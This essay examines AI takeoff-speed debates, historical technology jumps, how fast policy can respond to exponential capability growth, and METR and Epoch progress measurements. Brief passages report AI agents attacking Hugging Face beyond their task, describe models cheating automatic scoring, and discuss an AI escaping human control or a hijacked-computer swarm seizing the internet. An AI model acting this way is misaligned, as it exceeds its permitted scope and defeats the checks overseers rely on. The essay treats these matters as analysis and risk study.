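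The same figures count against the simplest form of the argument. Thousandfold growth is about five successive quadruplings. The models became far more useful, and Yudkowsky points out that many abilities seemed to emerge at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but none of the five quadruplings opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Size alone therefore doesn't produce such a gap, or at least not at every step. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, saying that the missing element might be a larger model, or a new design and a decade of research. They also concede that language and science, which may have been thresholds for our ancestors, need not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the start.

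AI Impacts objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the things humans now excel at. By that standard, it is quite unclear that humans surpassed earlier hominids by more than those hominids surpassed less refined animals. AI Impacts suggests that if someone had bred apes for science and engineering, there would probably have been animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were rather like humans but somewhat less capable. It also doubts that the human advantage lies mainly in individual brains. Humans share discoveries through language, so the leap may have been in group intelligence.

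Christiano makes the same objection and bases a forecast on it. He argues that evolution makes steady progress on what it optimises but can produce abrupt changes in other things. AI developers will be optimising usefulness itself, so usefulness should rise steadily. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit would not have missed such an easy gain.

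Yudkowsky replied that the reason for the leap matters less than the fact that it was possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and few of them separate humans from chimpanzees. So small changes of design must be able to turn a mind suited to chimpanzee life into one that can master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, which its ancestors never practised. AI developers might stumble on such a change too. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had offered a reason why the leap need not be repeated, then gone back to treating smooth progress as the default without showing that AI will follow it.

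The complaint is partly fair, but Christiano's explanation still makes the leap much less useful as a forecast, and it persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee case deserves little weight. How much less useful depends on whether developers optimise for the ability in question. They measure and sell coding skill, so they are unlikely to overlook large, easy gains in coding for long. An ability that nobody tests for or pays for could stay undeveloped, as technology did among apes, until some other change allowed it to develop.

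It is also uncertain whether direct selection would have made progress smoother. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* asks whether animals would have progressed towards civilisation much more continuously if something had optimised them more directly for reaching it. Its author expects Christiano to say yes and leans slightly towards no, but nobody can run the experiment to settle the question.

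### One missing insight

Some inventions do nothing useful until the last piece is in place. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI may be missing such a piece, perhaps long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training, both areas where AI systems lag behind people. If a company found the missing piece, its systems might become far more capable than all the others, much as humans became far more capable than other animals.

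The argument is stronger if intelligence is simple, because people tend to discover simple things in very few steps. AI Impacts lists reasons to think it is. Evolution found human intelligence fairly quickly. The mental moves needed to play the board game Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Current methods may already be the one algorithm intelligence requires, and need only more hardware and some adjustment. But this last possibility suggests continuous progress, since hardware usually accumulates gradually.

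AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology have been rare. So even if simple inventions cause jumps unusually often, any one of them is unlikely to cause one. To overcome this objection, proponents of the missing-insight argument would have to show that intelligence is exceptionally simple even among inventions, and that exceptionally simple inventions tend to cause jumps that historians have overlooked. AI Impacts calls the argument weak but says that evidence on both points would make it compelling.

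Yudkowsky lists counterexamples to smooth progress. The Wright brothers didn't improve on a slower aeroplane that already flew. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, broke the trend in computer Go with only a little innovation over earlier AI methods. AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicted protein shapes far better than specialists expected, by combining many pieces that one could probably have found scattered around the field.

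Reducing Suffering, a website of essays on ethics and the future, argues that flight and nuclear weapons differ from AI because they rest on relatively simple physics, whereas other systems have many components that interact in complex ways. A breakthrough in a complex system gets diluted. If one of a hundred equally important industries suddenly grew tenfold, the whole economy would grow by only 9%. The site says it knows of no jump in the size of the world economy, or in the capabilities of computers, as sharp as the one in aircraft. But dilution only dampens breakthroughs confined to one component, and Yudkowsky argues that general intelligence would improve most components at once.

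Christiano attributes the exceptions to how few people were working on the problem. In a later discussion with Ngo and colleagues, he said that few others had competed with the Wrights because their machine had to become much better before it was important. A small team can leap ahead in such a field. He would explain Go similarly. He expected the rating of the best programs to depend on research spending as well as time, and the field had moved from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind. He admitted that he did not know in detail what had happened in Go and that his account was closer to a prediction than a finding.

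AlphaFold 2 is harder for him to explain this way. Yudkowsky argued that only DeepMind knew how to combine so many parts into such a complicated system, an advantage that spending elsewhere in the field did not erase. But AlphaFold 2 had a weaker predecessor, AlphaFold, so a gradualist who looked only for "a slightly worse version" would find one. The two men never settled how much worse a version can be and still count.

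### Christiano's gradualism

*Takeoff speeds* argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI before anyone builds the real one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. Christiano adds that this weaker system would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the full version would bring. The first premise would not be reassuring without the second, because a weaker system with no noticeable effects would not warn anyone.

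He gives an economic reason to expect the forerunner to appear. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could only transform the world, for the sake of six months of enormous profits. Investors who see AGI coming will invest heavily. Once they do, they find and use the easy improvements, and each further gain takes a great deal of work. Progress in a crowded field is then the sum of many small advances. The same reasoning implies that jumps will happen in small or neglected fields, such as flight in 1903.

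Christiano turned this into a measurable forecast that world output will double within some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At today's pace, a doubling takes about 25 years.

| Doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

His "slow takeoff" therefore includes a stage in which the economy grows about six times as fast as it does now. He argued that people had misunderstood the word "slow". If weaker AI is already transforming the world, AI has a larger effect sooner, and the most powerful systems will arrive when strange things are already happening.

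Neither this forecast nor the reasoning behind it implies that AI is safe. In the comments on the 2021 exchange, Christiano wrote that he was predicting fairly continuous and predictable growth in the performance of AI systems, and was not claiming that AI carries little risk or even that the risk will emerge gradually. He also thought there was a substantial chance his forecast was wrong, and Alexander reports that he put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three. LeCun also expects gradual progress and infers from it that countermeasures will keep pace, but Christiano does not draw that inference.

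Christiano thinks gradual progress mainly changes which preparations make sense. Alexander explains that in a sudden takeoff, researchers would have to solve the technical problems in advance, with no chance to experiment, and a single group might control the result. A gradual takeoff would let researchers experiment on AI systems slightly below human level and give governments time to get involved, but the outcome would depend on competition between many companies and states, with nobody in charge.

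### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky first wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, and the two men then talked directly. He objected mainly to the second premise, that a slightly worse AI would have slightly smaller effects. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 necessary ideas but have far less than 95% of the final system's ability. Even if its ability came close, its effect on the world might be much smaller. A small improvement in technology can therefore produce a jump in ability or in impact.

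Yudkowsky asked where one could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and is now worth a tenth as much, or the cryptocurrency that had nearly all the ideas of Bitcoin a year earlier and handled a tenth of the transactions. These examples prove less than they seem to, because in markets where the winner takes most of the trade, a close rival may earn almost nothing even though customers experience gradual change, as mail-order shoppers did when Amazon arrived. Yudkowsky conceded a similar point, that whole industries do sometimes make money on the way to their final technology, but he thought it made no difference to the eventual outcome.

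Yudkowsky's more practical objection about impact was that rules and institutions would hold back useful but imperfect AI. A self-driving car needs permission to use the road, and a new vaccine needs approval even if a computer designed it quickly. An AI trying to escape human control would not wait for approval. Yudkowsky therefore expected world output to stay roughly on trend until an abrupt end. If he is right, Christiano's four-year doubling never appears, even if the underlying technology improves smoothly.

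Christiano accepted that such bottlenecks could matter. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day began to, because the accumulated improvements would all take effect at once. His forecast of smooth progress therefore assumes that people use each advance roughly when it becomes available.

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the conversation on what each view predicted for the near future. Christiano expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. He expected coding assistants to be poor, then slightly less poor, and to greatly speed up programming well before any catastrophe. He thought that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, was a radically better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and he offered to bet on it. Yudkowsky answered that he was confident mainly about the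 period after AI had risen well above human level. He had few firm expectations about the turbulent period before that, except that there would be various jumps.

Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought the other's theory was too hard to refute. Yudkowsky said that whatever happened, someone could look back and call some earlier system its forerunner. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky must be predicting something if he kept saying that others would be "caught flat-footed" by events. Both had a point, but Christiano makes predictions about the years before superintelligence, so his view can be proved wrong while people still have time to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky's view is compatible with a long run of ordinary years, so it is difficult to test early, though that has no bearing on whether he is right.

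Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about past progress. Yudkowsky admitted that the years from 2015 to 2020 had surprised him, but said the surprise was in the direction away from Hanson's view, because broad abilities had come from simpler methods than even he had expected. Christiano thought that Yudkowsky's view, if it implied anything about those years, had been much more wrong than right.

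In the later discussion, Yudkowsky listed what he thought gradualists needed to assume beyond the truism that big things take work. AGI would have to cost something like $100 billion, several parties would have to invest $10 billion first, and those $10 billion would have to buy a large part of the benefit. He himself thought that core research teams rarely work well with more than about fifty people. Christiano's argument therefore requires heavy spending, but heavy spending alone cannot establish it, because money smooths progress only if partial success pays.

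### How often technologies have jumped

Historical analogies may never settle whether AI abilities will jump, since AI resembles the Industrial Revolution in some ways and the atomic bomb in others. AI Impacts tried to count past jumps instead. It looked for single advances that equalled more than about ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and included only measures that people would think of using and would want to improve.

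By 2018, AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps and knew of several other likely ones, though its investigation was unfinished. It concluded that large jumps are rare, that any particular one is unlikely, and that no argument it had seen gave good reason to expect them more from AI than from other technologies. It also said the question was still open because many thoughtful people disagreed.

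To calculate a rate from the five cases, one would need to know how many trends the researchers searched, how many years those trends covered, and how the researchers chose them. The count overstates how often technology in general jumps if they started with technologies famous for sudden progress, and understates it if they missed measures that were obscure or that nobody had recorded. The count also depends on the curve the researchers fit to each past trend, as it did with the Royal Navy's warships.

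The rate is also hard to apply to AI. Ten years of progress is a very high threshold for a jump in a field that moves as fast as AI, and small chances across many measures can add up. Suppose ten independent measures matter, and each has a 1% chance of jumping in any given year. The chance of at least one jump over ten years is then 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Most such jumps would be harmless, as most past ones were, but the rarity of jumps in any one trend offers little reassurance to people who don't know which trend to watch.

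AI Impacts also considered whether AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board games by playing against itself, was a recent jump within AI, but it had not investigated the case. It said that a single jump among progress on many fronts would not have changed its view much unless people had previously tried to improve performance on the same measure, in which case it would have taken the popular expectation of sudden progress more seriously. It also gave little weight to the argument that a system able to replace people at every part of a job must already be far better than they are at some parts, since this is true of most replacements of one technology by another.

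In the discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed about whether such a count should matter at all. Bensinger compared relying on the count to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it might not have the book you want, because most shops don't sell books. He argued that once you know you are dealing with general intelligence, which has already taken over the world once, you can learn almost nothing from the record of telescopes and steam engines. He also said that physics does not depend on whether humans find a result impressive.

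Shah replied that a pattern across many technologies may have a cause that nobody has identified, and that people should expect it to continue until they have a specific reason to think otherwise. If one technology in twenty had made such a jump, he would start at about 5% for a new one. He would move well away from that figure if he learned that a bomb used entirely new physics. But he thought nobody should have expected anything special from the first conventional bomb big enough to destroy a football stadium, and he asked what made AGI more like a nuclear bomb than a conventional one. Bensinger pointed to the human brain, which can do biochemistry and particle physics although neither existed in the environment where it evolved. Shah did not see why the brain should be a different kind of thing from an artificial neural network, and he stayed near 5%.

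## The argument that smooth growth can still be too fast

Someone can reject nearly every argument for a jump, as Shah does, and still conclude that there is no time to wait. The critics in this group accept the smooth exponential but dispute the fourth step of the optimistic argument, that small steps give people time to notice problems, learn and adapt. Whether they have enough time depends on how long a step takes and how long people need to respond.

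### Continuous does not mean slow

A MIRI author who replied in 2025 to OpenAI's account of a "continuous world" pointed out that OpenAI also predicts, on the same page, that within a few years AI will begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. Change on that scale would be fast, and it would probably need something new, such as AI that improves itself, so it doesn't simply follow from past trends. The author guesses that OpenAI leaves "continuous" vague because it has to justify decisions that its own earlier views would have condemned.

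OpenAI could defend itself with a third meaning, that each system resembles the last closely enough for lessons to carry over. This is compatible with very fast change, so the charge of incoherence goes a little too far. But lessons take time to learn, and if five centuries of change were spread evenly over five years, each month would bring about eight years' worth, with no jump on the chart. Foreseeing this would help only so much. As the MIRI author puts it, predictability doesn't make things safer "if the thing you can predict is that the situation will be insane".

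Progress in computer-generated faces was both fast and continuous. In 2014, generative adversarial networks, which pit one neural network that makes images against another that is trained to detect the fakes, produced crude black-and-white faces. By late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic. Each project made minor improvements and used more computing power, so none leapt far ahead of the others. People who followed the research had about four years to prepare for convincing fake portraits.

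Continuous progress can also concentrate power. Rifles became slightly more accurate each decade, yet the countries rich enough to make them still gained a large advantage over those that weren't. Progress can stay smooth even when AI is improving AI, because a feedback loop can produce a smooth exponential, as it does in economic growth.

Continuity does help with faults that people can fix as they appear. If each AI is only slightly stronger than its predecessors, including the ones that monitor it, a system with bad aims will probably fail visibly before it can do anything irreversible. Its developer can then withdraw it like any other faulty product. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that people are usually doomed when a true jump happens, whereas under continuous progress overseers can see critical variables changing faster and slow down or pause. This is the best argument for preferring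 a continuous world, but it assumes that overseers can act before the period of rapid change is over.

### How far AI moves during a response

Suppose that people need R months from noticing a problem to having a working remedy. By the formula for looking ahead on an exponential curve, a quantity that doubles every d months meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(R/d)

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, on 2 August 2026, so R was 24 months. Published estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double include seven months, four months and 89 days.

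| Response time | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold | about 295-fold |

Counting only these 24 months makes the lawmakers look faster than they were, since the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. But companies knew the final text in 2024 and had duties under it from August 2025, so they could start to comply before anyone could fine them.

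The same formula gives the amount of warning people would have. If they become alarmed when a quantity reaches one tenth of some critical level, they have log2 10, or about 3.3, doubling times left. That is 23 months at the slowest of the three rates, 13 at the middle one and 10 at the fastest. A two-year response begun then would finish too late in all three cases, though by less than a month in the first.

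To finish in time, people would have to start earlier. If the critical level were a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, a two-year response would have to begin when the horizon was about 15 hours for a doubling time of seven months, 2.6 hours for four months, and 34 minutes for 89 days. An AI that handles half-hour tasks doesn't look much like one that can do a month's work alone.

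Warning time also starts only when somebody notices the growth, as the owner of Kurzweil's lake found out. *If Anyone Builds It* replaces the lily pads with bacteria that double every hour in a dish. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, then only hours to cover the dish. A spot one millimetre across fills about one part in 8,000 of a nine-centimetre dish, so it would cover the dish after 13 doublings, or 13 hours. (Real colonies spread from their edges and take longer.) The website adds a saying that people can react to exponential change only too early or too late, which is a good joke but not always true. Savings that grow by 2% a year take more than a century to grow tenfold, which leaves plenty of time to react.

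People's habit of expecting the present pace to continue, which Kurzweil described, makes the problem worse. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) cite the physicist Albert Bartlett, who called our inability to understand the exponential function humanity's greatest shortcoming. If a measure that doubles every four months stands at 1 today, a planner who expects last year's gain of 0.875 to repeat each year will prepare for 2.75 in two years' time, when the actual value will be 64.

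O'Neill and colleagues describe the seven-month doubling as AI becoming more than three times as capable each year, and over a thousand times as capable within six years. That goes beyond the evidence, because the doubling is in the length of tasks AI can complete, and nobody has shown how danger depends on task length. They add that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks.

Some rules become outdated more slowly. A law that lists the dangerous abilities of 2024 models may be useless by 2026, but a duty to test each new model before release can cover new abilities too, as long as the tests are updated to match.

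### The same curve as a reason for alarm

Dario Amodei sees much the same curve as Altman and finds it frightening. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that there had been a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI can do, even as the public's mood changed. AI had struggled with primary-school arithmetic three years earlier, and some of the best engineers he had met were now using it for almost all of their coding. He wrote that if the exponential continued, which he called uncertain, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

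He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing around 2027 and thinking ten times as fast as we do. A competent national security adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century. The country's sudden arrival is odd in an essay about smooth progress, which would produce a series of less capable countries first. But he thought the full version might be only one or two years away, so people would have little time to practise on the earlier ones.

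At that stage he still wanted limited rules, with stronger ones to follow if the evidence supported them. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued directly that AI can go from an amusing toy to the whole country of geniuses in the several years that the US Congress can take to act. Starting early was difficult, he explained, because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. For that reason Anthropic had first supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. Now he wanted compulsory independent testing of the strongest models, with government power to block their release, and he worried that policymakers' early steps were at least a year behind.

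The best objection to starting a response while the curve is still low is that its designers have to guess what they are responding to. Starting at a sixty-fourth of the critical level gives them enough time. If they wait for clear evidence, their response will fit the problem better but may come too late.

By September 2026, Amodei wanted to slow AI itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a target that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gives no calculation for this. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about three-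 to eightfold in 6 to 12 months, and a law that takes two years to pass would come too late. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that because laws take time, companies should also set standards together voluntarily.

In the essay, Amodei also answers the old objection that nobody would know what to do with the time gained by slowing down. He thinks it was fair in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. Trying to fix that behaviour then was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do show this behaviour, so he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

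His next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), one option is to wait 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor. Suppose that each generation takes four months and doubles the time horizon, and that the full wait is added to those four months. A 90-day wait would stretch the doubling time to about seven months, and the time horizon would grow 11-fold during a two-year response instead of 64-fold. The wait would gain much less time if companies could do the next model's groundwork during it. A one-time delay also does less than one repeated every generation. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks lengthens the warning only once, by about six weeks.

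Amodei is not a neutral source. Much of what he says about the speed of progress comes from inside his own company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and may profit from a reputation for powerful products. Slowing down would also cost it money. Some politicians think he asks for too little. Common Dreams reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants to ban any AI too powerful for humans to control.

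The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, asks for a much longer delay. Its first scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* summarises as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. AI companies would publish nearly everything except the models themselves, and several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence slowly instead of racing in secret. Thomas Larsen, one of its six authors, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". At that pace, a law that took two years to pass could still take effect during the transition, which would be over too soon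 if it lasted only a year.

Even this plan allows rapid growth. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that in the scenario the economy still roughly doubles every year, and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, describes an even milder slowdown in a comment that appears in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. It would be temporary, and the rate would still be much faster than today's. Ball and Altman may therefore expect similar speeds for some years, but disagree about whether anyone needs to impose a limit.

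The main practical objection to all these plans is that rivals may not join in. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, global competition and tensions with China among the obstacles. Kokotajlo replies that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. The objection is a serious difficulty for the plans, but it doesn't shorten the response times.

### Harm without a jump

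Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue in *If Anyone Builds It* that speed doesn't decide the outcome. Their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass us. Threshold effects just make it more urgent to react. They mock the idea of waiting until AI is slightly better than people at everything by comparing it to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon, which would be millions of years later and only two days before they arrive.

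Amodei and the AI Futures Project want to slow AI down because they think time changes the outcome, so they can't accept this claim without qualification. The two positions are compatible only if the outcome depends on what people do with the time. Ten extra years would change the outcome if researchers used them to learn how to align superintelligence, but if they made no progress, the same disaster would happen ten years later.

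Harm could also come from AI systems that do what their owners want. *Continuity Assumptions* points out that some problems may get harder if progress is continuous, because people could align each human-level system almost perfectly and still not have secured a good outcome. Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and makers of culture. If AI gradually takes over those roles, that need fades, and people's formal powers may fade with it. The losses can reinforce one another, for example when those who gain economic power use it to shape laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any AI seizing power.

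There might be little to notice. Suppose that every year AI takes over a tenth of the work that people still do. People's share of the work falls by ten percentage points in the first year and by less each year after that. After 24 years, people do 8% of the work. That is close to the share of Americans with paid jobs in Plan A, so a slowdown long enough to make superintelligence safe could still lead to the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

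Optimists can answer that such a slow process leaves plenty of time to respond. People would see wages fall and could tax AI companies, share out ownership or reserve certain decisions for humans while they still had the votes. That is a good answer to the claim that nobody would notice, but Kulveit and colleagues need to show that people would notice and still not stop, because they would lose too much by stopping. A firm that keeps its human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back its army's AI may fear its neighbours. If they are wrong about these pressures, gradual disempowerment is the kind of danger that smooth progress makes easiest to handle, but if they are right, more time helps only if people use it to agree on limits.

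### Whether protection can keep up

The response-time calculation assumes that people respond as slowly as they always have. Optimists reply that AI will speed up defences and institutions too, and Amodei partly agrees. In Part 2, he expects AI systems pointed in the right direction to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process, and that AI simulation could soon replace some of the slow experiments.

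For this reply to work, protection has to grow at least as fast as the demands on it. If the demands double every d months and protection doubles every e months, then after t months

protection / demands = (starting ratio) × 2^(t/e − t/d)

If the need for protection doubles every four months and the protection available doubles every six, both grow exponentially, and defenders can truthfully report that they have never been better equipped. But the ratio of protection to need halves every year, so defenders who start with four times the protection they need have no margin left after two years. If protection instead grows as fast as the need but is always a year behind, it covers only an eighth of the need.

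AI can speed up only part of a response. Suppose that half of a 24-month process is drafting, analysis and testing, which AI does ten times as fast, and the other half is consultation, votes and court cases, which it can't shorten. The whole process then takes a little over 13 months. At a four-month doubling time, AI grows about tenfold in that period, compared with 64-fold in 24 months. Even if the drafting, analysis and testing took no time, AI would grow eightfold during the remaining twelve months. Drug regulators face the same limit, since they must first decide, at their usual pace, which simulations they will accept. Software defence should do better, because AI can find a flaw and write the repair, although people still have to install it on every affected computer, including those in hospitals.

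Defenders must also be able to trust the AI that helps them. The MIRI author objects that nobody knows how to build a system that will reliably try to solve the alignment problem, and that an AI able to solve it may also be able to cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or how far apart those two levels are. This objection is weakest where people can check the AI's work, for example by running a test to confirm a flaw it reports in a program. It is much stronger when they ask an AI whether its successor is safe, because they have no comparable test for the answer.

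## Whether measured AI progress has been smooth

Altman and Amodei both assume that AI progress is smooth, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's capability index are the best tests of this assumption. On both measures, the best systems have kept improving, and no single release is clearly outside the measurement error. But growth on both became much faster around 2024, so neither series follows a single straight line.

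### How the doubling time depends on the starting date

In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026 METR published new estimates for 14 models, using an enlarged task suite. The new suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or longer, up from 14.

| Models released | Doubling time on the original tasks | Doubling time on the new tasks |
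|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets show confidence intervals, and the 197-day figure includes older estimates for models from before 2023. If the horizon had followed one exponential, its growth rate would be about the same whatever the starting date. But on the new tasks, its yearly growth was 3.6-fold measured from 2019, 7-fold from 2023 and 17-fold from 2024.

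The evidence for a speed-up is also weaker on the original tasks, where the intervals for 2019 and 2023 overlap widely. METR's new tasks steepened the trend by lowering its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in their spread of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the suite without rigid selection rules. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 8.5 minutes on the original tasks, but only from 3.5 to 3.6 minutes on the new ones.

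A trend measured from 2024 also starts at the end of a slow period. On the new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024, less than double that of the first GPT-4, released 14 months earlier. Over the next nine months the horizon doubled about three and a half times, to just under an hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Measuring progress by task length may have exaggerated this burst, because much of it fell below 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

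That can't explain the whole speed-up. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, yet the horizon still grew from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later. That is a doubling time of about 113 days, well under seven months.

Some other choices in the analysis matter much less. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although people sometimes failed a task and METR sometimes had to estimate the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the calculation, using code written almost entirely by AI. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. The reason is simple. If every human time is wrong by the same factor c, then

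log(c · h) = log c + log h

and the whole line moves up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler mentions one that he could not test for, that METR may have used stronger people on the harder tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, so this part of the scale is the least secure.

### How large a jump the measurements could hide

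METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in January ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The upper limit is 2.1 doublings above the lower one, or about nine months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. On the original tasks, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which is two years of progress at one doubling every seven months. Comparisons between models are more reliable than these intervals suggest, because much of the uncertainty comes from the selection of tasks, and all the models attempt largely the same ones. Noise could still hide a jump of a few months' progress or create the appearance of one.

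OpenAI's o3 came out 51 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with twice the time horizon, 121 minutes against 60. That doubling came a little over five months sooner than a trend that doubles every seven months would predict, but little more than a month sooner than one that doubles every 89 days. The confidence intervals are 32 to 106 minutes for Claude and 74 to 201 for o3, so nobody can say with much confidence how large the jump was.

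METR's later revisions are of a similar size. In March 2026, according to its tracker, METR corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps a statistical fit from producing extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file in October put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours, down from 5.3 in January.

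The problem is worse for the strongest models. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the tracker and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it treated cheating, meaning attempts that satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the task. Those two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR did not consider the result robust. Any claim that the horizon stayed on trend through the summer of 2026, or that it broke away from it, therefore depends on how cheating is treated.

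The November revision by Kinniment and colleagues doesn't remove the difficulty, because it includes work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

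### Epoch's index and the change of slope

Epoch's capability index is a steadier measure of progress in 2026. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reports that the best score's growth rose by about 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. A later Epoch estimate gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

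Was Astra a jump? It came out 1.07 years after GPT-5, so the trend predicts a score of

150 + 14 × 1.07 = 165.0

at the lower rate and

150 + 15 × 1.07 = 166.1

at the higher one. Astra's 167 is therefore 0.9 to 2 points above expectation, which is between about three weeks and just under two months of progress. Even this small surplus may not be real. Epoch re-estimates all the scores when it adds results, and o1 has stood at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in another. If Epoch rounded Astra's score to the nearest whole number, the true value could be half a point lower. Those two effects together would remove the smaller surplus entirely.

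The change in 2024, by contrast, led to a large gap from the earlier trend. If 15 points a year is 90% faster than before, the earlier rate was about 7.9 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score would have predicted about 153 in September 2026. Astra scored 14 points higher, which put it 21 months ahead of the old trend, although no single release need have been more than a few weeks ahead of anyone's expectations.

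AI Impacts looks for single advances far above the trend, so its method would detect no discontinuity here. In the mathematical sense, a line with a sharp bend is continuous but not smooth, because its slope changes suddenly. The bend matters more than the lack of a jump to people who have to respond, because they have roughly half as long as they had planned between any two levels of the index. Optimists can fairly claim that progress has been continuous, but not that the past rate was a safe guide to the future one, since anyone who relied on it in early 2024 was wrong by a factor of almost two.

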